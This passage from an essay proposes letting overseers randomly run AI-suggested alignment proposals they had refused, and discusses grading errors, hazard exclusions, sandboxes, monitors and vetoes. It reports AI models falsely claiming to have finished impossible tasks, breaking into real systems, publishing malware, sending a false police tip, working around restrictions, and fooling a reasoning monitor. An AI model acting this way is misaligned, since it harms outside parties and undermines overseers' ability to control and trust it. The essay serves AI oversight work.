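Solving for s gives (r − f)/(1 − m − f). The table shows this value for the recorded rates in the running example, ignoring sampling error.

| Grading errors | True rate, approved | True rate, eligible rejects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
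| None | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Pass 10% of failures, miss 20% of successes | 57% | 14% | 43 points |
| Pass 20% of failures, miss no successes | 38% | 0% | 38 points |

In the last row, all 12 successes among the random runs are grading errors, so they are no reason for a laboratory to relax its approval threshold.

If the graders make the same kinds of errors in both groups, the recorded gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − m − f). These errors make the overseers look less skilled than they are, but they don't reverse the comparison unless the graders are wrong more often than right.

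However, the errors may well differ between groups. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites a test in which GPT-5.5 was given impossible coding tasks and lied about having completed them in 29% of attempts. Overseers refuse some proposals because they think the work can't be done. If they are right, agents will attempt more impossible work in the random runs than in the approved ones, so false reports of success may be more common in the random runs.

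Graders who share the overseers' beliefs would cause the opposite error. In the 19th century, most physicists accepted that light travels through a medium called the ether. A panel in 1880 would probably have refused a proposal that did without it, and other physicists would have been inclined to grade the finished work as a failure. Hiding the panel's verdict from them wouldn't have helped, since they would have objected to the idea itself. The draw would then have seemed to confirm the refusal.

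Physicists corrected the mistake because later experiments exposed it. In alignment, the decisive test might be to deploy a dangerous AI system and see how it behaves, which nobody can safely do. AI agents can also make mistakes that a person wouldn't, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test, which would then behave well because it was being tested. If many runs share a flaw like this, their labels will all be wrong in the same way, and the usual confidence interval won't reflect the error.

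### Ways to get more reliable labels

One reply is that unreliable labels are a problem for every method of judging AI research, including a track record based only on approved proposals. That track record also has a biased sample, which random approval corrects. This is a good reason to use random approval, but not to trust the resulting success rate.

The simplest way to get better labels is to draw only from proposals with measurable results. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because public tests for them exist, so they could measure whether a method works rather than relying on a person's judgment. They also kept one test for each failure hidden from the AARs, and the top-ranked method improved on the untrained model in all ten hidden tests. A hidden test gives a better outcome label than a score the agent has been trying to raise, but it is still a proxy for how a model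 behaves in use. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Restricting the draw this way creates another group of proposals that have no chance of being run. A laboratory has to report the size of this group along with the success rate, as it does for the excluded class, and can't use the result to claim that its overseers judge conceptual work well.

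Laboratories can also measure how often their graders are wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests testing AI judgement on finished research that is too recent for the model to have seen. The same test works for human graders who don't know the results. Suppose a laboratory adds 50 studies to the grading queue, all with flaws that later work exposed, and the graders pass 10 of them. The estimated f is 20%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 33%. If the graders miss no real successes, the true success rate among the eligible rejects could be anything from zero to about 10%, even before sampling error. Fifty studies are enough to reveal a serious problem but not to correct for it precisely. Errors that people have already found may also be easier to spot than those they haven't.

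Graders need more than the agent's own write-up. In InnovationEval, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeated runs that had inflated its results. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that an AI reviewer can't be trusted on its own, and that reviewers who also examine a project's artifacts uncover three types of failure. Independent reruns are even better where they are feasible. In the project that Maier describes, the agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. Graders can use such a ledger to find wrong numbers, but not to find correct numbers that were misinterpreted. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

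Researchers hope to judge conceptual work by breaking each hard judgement into easier ones. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until a person has to check only one crucial step. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that some of the smaller judgements will still be hard, and that existing methods can't reliably recombine uncertain answers that depend on each other. Until someone solves these problems, a laboratory could have two groups with opposing views grade each conceptual run, and report the success rate each group finds. If the rates are 10% and 40%, that range describes the evidence better than the 25% average. The true rate could still lie outside the range if both groups share a mistake.

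### Predicting results without running experiments

A laboratory would need fewer random runs if it could predict their results, and several teams were working on this in 2026. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small models trained to predict which of two ideas will score higher, using 11,488 pairs from 724 public leaderboards. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) tests whether five leading models can forecast the numerical results of 288 ideas. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) examines whether better forecasts lead to better choices of experiments on a fixed budget. Chen and colleagues want such forecasters for experiments that take too long to run in the hundreds.

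Earlier studies found that language models pick the better of two ideas more often than chance. This is compatible with the models' poor performance on TASTE, because on TASTE they had to predict researchers' preferences, not experimental results. A model that forecast results perfectly would lose points on TASTE whenever researchers preferred the idea that turned out worse.

A forecaster trained on a public leaderboard also has the selective-labels problem, because the leaderboard lists only methods that someone thought worth running and reporting. The forecaster may do well on ordinary ideas but badly on the unusual ones that overseers refuse. Randomly approved runs can supply the missing outcomes for both training and testing.

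The forecast correction described earlier can make random runs more informative. If calibrated forecasts explain a share R² of the variation in outcomes, n runs give about as much information as n/(1 − R²) runs without forecasts. With an R² of 25%, 60 runs are as informative as 80. In Si and colleagues' study, the reviewers' early scores for an AI idea's effectiveness had a correlation of 0.17 with the final scores, an R² of 3%. With forecasts that weak, 60 runs would be about as informative as 62.

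A laboratory might go further and let the forecaster refuse proposals, which would be quicker than convening a panel. As with an overseer, the laboratory would discover mistaken refusals only if it ran some of the refused proposals anyway. Suppose the forecaster gave each of 600 refused proposals at most a 5% chance of success, and the laboratory ran 60 of them chosen at random. If the forecasts were right, three or fewer would succeed on average, so 12 successes would show that the forecaster had badly underestimated the proposals it refused.

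## Which proposals to keep out of the draw: incident records and official rules

Overseers usually refuse a proposal because they expect it to fail, it doesn't fit the laboratory's plans, or its method looks unsound. If such a refusal was right, running the proposal after a random approval wastes about $2,000 of compute. The laboratory bears the whole loss and can afford it, so these proposals can go into the draw.

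A proposal should stay out of the draw if it could cause harm that is severe, irreversible, or borne by people outside the laboratory, even if overseers' main objection is something else. For example, the main problem with a plan to email 10,000 strangers to test an implausible theory of persuasion is that it's a bad idea, but it should stay out because it would bother people who never agreed to take part.

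Overseers can still approve hazardous work deliberately, with safeguards, if they decide that the benefits justify the risk. Security research often needs such a decision. Hazardous work chosen at random would run even though the overseers had decided that the benefits did not justify the risk.

For each of six areas, the table lists a proposal to exclude from the draw and a less hazardous one on the same subject that could enter if the hazard panel cleared it.

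| Area | Keep out of the draw | Could enter the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Order flu virus variants to test which mutations defeat vaccines | Predict the stability of harmless enzymes from published data |
| Offensive cyber work | Find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used server software | Rank flaws that vendors have already fixed by how serious they were |
| Models with harmful traits | Train a frontier model with internet access to deceive its testers | Train a small model the same way on a sealed machine, then delete it |
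| Live outside systems | Let agents practise tasks on randomly chosen websites | Let them practise on saved copies of the pages |
| The AI system's own oversight | Replace the monitor that reads the system's logs | Test the new monitor on old logs |
| AI self-improvement | Let the system change how its successor is trained | Test the change on a small model and report to people |

### Equipoise

Doctors face a similar question when they assign patients to treatments at random. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that a trial is ethical if the expert community is genuinely divided over which treatment is better, even if each doctor has a preference. He called this condition clinical equipoise. The Common Rule, which governs most federally funded American research on people, requires an ethics board to find the risks reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, and usually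 requires participants to give informed consent.

Freedman's condition, equipoise, concerns doubt across the whole field, so a proposal can meet it even if the overseer who refuses it feels no doubt. Safety researchers in the TASTE study agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, so many close calls would probably meet the condition. But equipoise exists to protect patients, and an experiment on a small model has no patients. A laboratory may run a proposal that every expert expects to fail, because doing so risks only compute.

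A proposal that involves people should enter the draw only after an ethics board has approved the exact version that would run, with consent from the participants. For example, an AI system might propose testing whether longer conversations with a chatbot make lonely users more dependent on it.

Some ethicists reject equipoise. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody argued in 2003 that research isn't treatment, and that investigators should instead avoid exploiting participants. But equipoise and Miller and Brody's alternative both assume that the people at risk are participants, and someone who runs a website that an AI agent ends up on has not agreed to anything.

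### Dangerous biology and chemistry

In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research, which is research that could also be used to cause harm. The new policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which is work that could seriously harm society by making a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread more easily, resist treatment or defeat a vaccine. The flu proposal in the table would probably count as this kind of research.

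Unclear cases form a separate category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. Before an agency funds such a project, an independent body must review it, ideally within 90 days, to confirm that it doesn't meet the definition of banned research. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue their guidance, and an earlier suspension of this research stays in force until the guidance and the review process exist. An AI laboratory can likewise send its unclear cases to a qualified reviewer and keep them out of the draw until the review is finished.

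A laboratory can't use the policy as its whole hazard list, because the policy leaves out much of what an AI system would propose:

- It doesn't prohibit purely computational work unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. A model that predicts which mutations defeat vaccines would be permissible, although it might help someone make the virus.
- It binds institutions that receive federal money for life sciences research, and only encourages others to follow it.
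- It covers biological agents and toxins derived from them, but not synthetic chemicals, so a search for new nerve agents falls outside it.

The laboratory should exclude all of these on its own authority. It also needs a limit on exclusions, or an anxious panel could exclude nearly everything. The policy counts an outcome as potential if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", but not if it is possible but highly unlikely. Even so, Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports experts' concern that the restrictions could weaken preparation for future outbreaks.

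The old policy relied on lists, while the new one is based on each project's risk. A laboratory probably needs both written criteria and a hazard panel that can override them.

### Cyber work and live outside systems

Cyber proposals are hard to screen because an exercise with a fictional target can reach real computers. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

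One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

A hazard panel might well have cleared these exercises based on their descriptions, which specified an invented target in a sealed environment. So the panel also has to check the actual set-up. Testing the model beforehand may not help much, because Anthropic's pre-release audits had found no signs of misalignment this severe.

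Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported a similar incident in August, in which an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the lower "High" level needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one needs them during development too. A laboratory that approves research at random needs rules that apply during development, because the random runs take place before release.

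Even an ordinary task can go wrong on a live website. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, the company described four types of unintended action:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around a token or a fee to reach restricted data
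- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-access tool

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a task much like the one in the table. It had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms. The police found the tip marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

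Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It attributed most of them to "persistence", which it defined as Claude working "around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task, as quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that in many of the cases, people had given Claude an ambiguous or impossible task.

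That is a particular problem for random approval, because overseers refuse some proposals for being vague or impossible, and the draw would give agents more of these tasks than ordinary approval does. In one of the September incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task. Every random run should therefore let the agent stop and report that the task is impossible, and the graders should record that as an ordinary failure.

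Anthropic responded to the October findings by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour. It also built tools that blocked every described case in tests, moved some public evaluations offline or stopped them, and began moving internal agents to central infrastructure with stronger containment. It is also changing its training, but acknowledged that training alone is not yet enough. A laboratory that uses random approval should likewise start with no live internet access for any randomly selected run.

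### Harmful models, oversight and self-improvement

Researchers often deliberately train models to misbehave, so a laboratory that excluded all such work would lose a large part of alignment research. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers, for example, worked on deception and flattery in small models. The danger depends mostly on what the model can do and what it can reach. A reasonable rule would admit such proposals only if the models are no more capable than those anyone can already download and run on machines with no outside connection.

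Proposals that change the AI system's own oversight should be kept out of the draw. A lighter monitor might save compute, but if it missed misconduct, nobody could trust the runs it had monitored, including those approved at random. Testing the lighter monitor on old logs avoids this problem because the existing monitor stays in place. The exclusion should also cover proposals that change the random number generator, the hazard criteria or the grading system. In the Manila lending trial, an account officer altered the random assignments, and an AI agent with access to the relevant files could do the same.

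**Self-improvement** is the hardest area to screen because the official thresholds apply to whole models or companies, not to single experiments. Anthropic bases its threshold for AI research on AI doubling the rate of progress. OpenAI's 2025 framework counts self-improvement as Critical if, among other conditions, AI lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework has one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI development and another for AI that can fully automate a research team's work.

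No ordinary proposal would cross any of these lines on its own, but 35 improvements that each make training 2% more efficient would together double its efficiency. In the running example, the random runs produce 12 successes and the approved runs produce 150, so keeping this work out of the draw would do little if the overseers approve it freely. The laboratory has to limit the total from both. In the draw, it can include tests on small models whose results go to people, and exclude anything that alters a frontier training run or lets an agent start one.

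Laboratories also rewrite these frameworks often. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The company substantially revised the policy in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August. Exclusion criteria that cite a framework should therefore name the version, so that a revision doesn't silently change which proposals can run.

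### Hazards that the screening misses

Suppose the panel has missed six hazardous proposals among the 600 eligible rejects. With a 10% draw, each has a 90% chance of not running. The chance that none of them runs is 0.9⁶, or 53%, so the laboratory has a 47% chance of running at least one. Over five rounds like this one, that chance rises to 96%.

The approved proposals carry the same risk. If the panel also missed one hazard per 100 approved proposals, the 300 approved runs would include an average of three hazards, compared with 0.6 among the random runs. Random approval would then increase the laboratory's existing risk by a fifth.

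Sixty runs without an incident are weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible with an incident rate of up to about 5%, or nearly 30 dangerous proposals among the 600. At that rate, the laboratory would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no incidents in 60 runs (0.95⁶⁰). To lower that upper limit to one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 runs without an incident, or 50 rounds.

People also have to notice an incident before they can count it. Anthropic found the false police tip on September 28, ten weeks after Claude sent it. If people noticed only a third of incidents, the limit after 60 apparently clean runs would be about 15%.

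Serious incidents can be far rarer than this. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found the first three break-ins, which involved six runs. At that rate, 60 runs would have about a one-in-400 chance of including a break-in.

A missed hazard matters more when the possible harm is larger. Suppose each hazardous run has a 10% chance of causing a $1 million accident. With 0.6 hazardous runs a round, the expected harm is $60,000 a round, half the compute bill. If the accident would cost $1 billion, the expected harm is $60 million. Even if each hazardous run had only a one-in-1,000 chance of causing that accident, the expected harm would be $600,000, five times the compute bill. The threshold for "non-trivial likelihood" should therefore be lower when the possible harm is greater.

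A second panel can look for missed hazards without running any of the proposals. The American biology policy lets its review body randomly audit up to 25% of researchers' statements that their work is not dangerous. If a laboratory randomly audited 150 of its 600 eligible rejects, the sample would have an 82% chance of including at least one of the six hazards, although the second panel would still have to recognise it.

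Rereading only the 60 selected proposals before they start is more efficient. If the second panel catches half the hazards the first one missed, the chance of running at least one hazardous proposal falls from 47% to 26%. The laboratory should then count each proposal it removes as ten, because it audited only one in ten. A single removal would raise the estimated size of the excluded class from 100 to 110.

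The American audit covers only declarations that work is safe, so it can't reveal unnecessary exclusions. To find these, a laboratory can also have its second panel reread a few excluded proposals without running them.

### When the AI system submits more proposals

A system rewarded for getting its proposals run has a reason to submit more of them, and each extra submission is another chance for the panel to miss a hazard. The system needn't have a hidden plan for this to happen, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its September incidents.

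The table starts with the running example, in which the panel misses one hazard in every 100 eligible rejects. The number of submissions increases from there.

| Situation | Eligible rejects | Random runs | Expected hazardous runs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 600 | 60 | 0.6 | 47% |
| Ten times as many, 10% draw | 6,000 | 600 | 6 | Over 99% |
| Ten times as many, capped at 60 runs | 6,000 | 60 | 0.6 | 45% |
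| The same cap, but tired reviewers miss three in 100 | 6,000 | 60 | 1.8 | 84% |

A cap on random runs keeps the risk from growing with the number of submissions, and it keeps the compute bill at $120,000 instead of $1.2 million. But the panel still has to read every proposal, and it will probably read less carefully if it gets ten times as many. The laboratory therefore also needs to cap submissions at the number the panel can review properly.

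Neither cap stops a system from concentrating its proposals on one idea. If it submits 50 variants of a refused proposal and each has a 10% chance, there is about a 99% chance that at least one will run. To prevent this, someone other than the AI system can group the variants into families before the draw. The laboratory then draws families and runs one randomly chosen variant from each selected family, so extra variants don't improve an idea's chances.

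Drawing only one variant from a family still allows an unbiased estimate. If 600 rejects form 120 families of five, drawing 60 families and one variant from each gives every proposal a 10% chance. It also reaches 60 separate ideas, whereas drawing 60 proposals at random would reach about 49. A family of 50 would make the estimate somewhat less precise, because each of its variants would have a much smaller chance of being drawn and a much larger weight.

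Caps don't prevent a system from disguising dangerous work, which is another reason for the panel to check what access a run would have instead of relying on the run's description.

### Limiting the damage from a bad run

Sandboxing means running an experiment in an environment with no route to outside systems. If the sandbox contains 90% of hazardous runs, the expected number that escape falls from 0.6 to 0.06 a round. But the failures may be correlated. One outside partner had built all four exercises that led to Anthropic's break-ins. If the random runs share a flawed sandbox, every hazardous run could escape at once. A laboratory should test the sandbox before each round by trying to reach the internet from inside it.

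**Staged approval** splits a run into steps with increasing access or scale, and a person or a separate monitor reviews each step before the next begins. An agent might first write its code, then run it on invented data, and get access to the full model only after a review. This helps with hazards that build up slowly, but less with fast ones such as a false tip, which takes seconds to send.

**A stop right** lets overseers end any run at any time. OpenAI used one in August 2026, when it paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run to strengthen its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The American biology policy requires researchers to stop at once if their work may meet the definition of banned research, and to notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

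Nobody can watch an agent continuously, though. The runs in Anthropic's September assessment lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks any attempt it finds before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic tested one type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run. It would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

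Suppose the sandbox contains 90% of hazardous runs, the stages reveal half of the rest, and the live monitor stops 80% of what remains. The expected number of uncontained hazardous runs would fall to 0.006 per round, or about one every 170 rounds. This estimate assumes the three protections fail independently. A model that can convince a monitor that its surroundings are simulated might also persuade a reviewer between stages, so the true rate could be much higher.

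These protections also affect the estimate, because a proposal that needs live data will fail in a sandbox even if the idea is sound. The laboratory should put approved runs under the same restrictions where it can, and otherwise report that the success rate of the eligible rejects describes sandboxed runs only.

### Human authority and the veto

Some overseers will object that a lottery weakens human authority over the AI system, because the laboratory can run a proposal they refused. Staff may stop treating refusals as final, and the AI system may learn to treat them as setbacks it can get around. Most of the October incidents involved working around a restriction, which makes this worry concrete.

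Supporters can reply that the overseers control the whole arrangement. They set the approval probability, the caps and the exclusion criteria, and they can veto any run before it starts or while it is under way. The AI system has no vote in any of this. On this view, a random run is a way for people to test their own judgement, much like the American audits. It could also strengthen the overseers' authority, because they can defend their refusals with evidence if the results of random runs support them.

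The reply is convincing only if the controls work. An AI system that can improve its odds by submitting more variants does have some influence over what runs, and overseers who get into trouble for using the veto don't really have one. The veto should take effect immediately, with the written reason given afterward, and managers should not count vetoes against the people who use them.

Vetoes, like other cancelled runs, widen the range of possible success rates. If the overseers veto 30 of the 60 selected proposals and six of the rest succeed, the range is 10% to 60%, which is almost useless. The laboratory should accept this loss of precision instead of limiting the veto. If vetoes are common, it can ask whether the hazard criteria are too loose or whether the overseers just dislike the draw.

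It should also tell the AI system truthfully that the overseers sometimes run refused proposals to check their own judgement, that resubmitting an idea doesn't improve its chances, and that a veto is final. After several rounds without incident, someone will suggest a larger draw or a shorter list of exclusions. People should decide whether to make that change, and if the AI system suggests it, the suggestion belongs in the excluded class.
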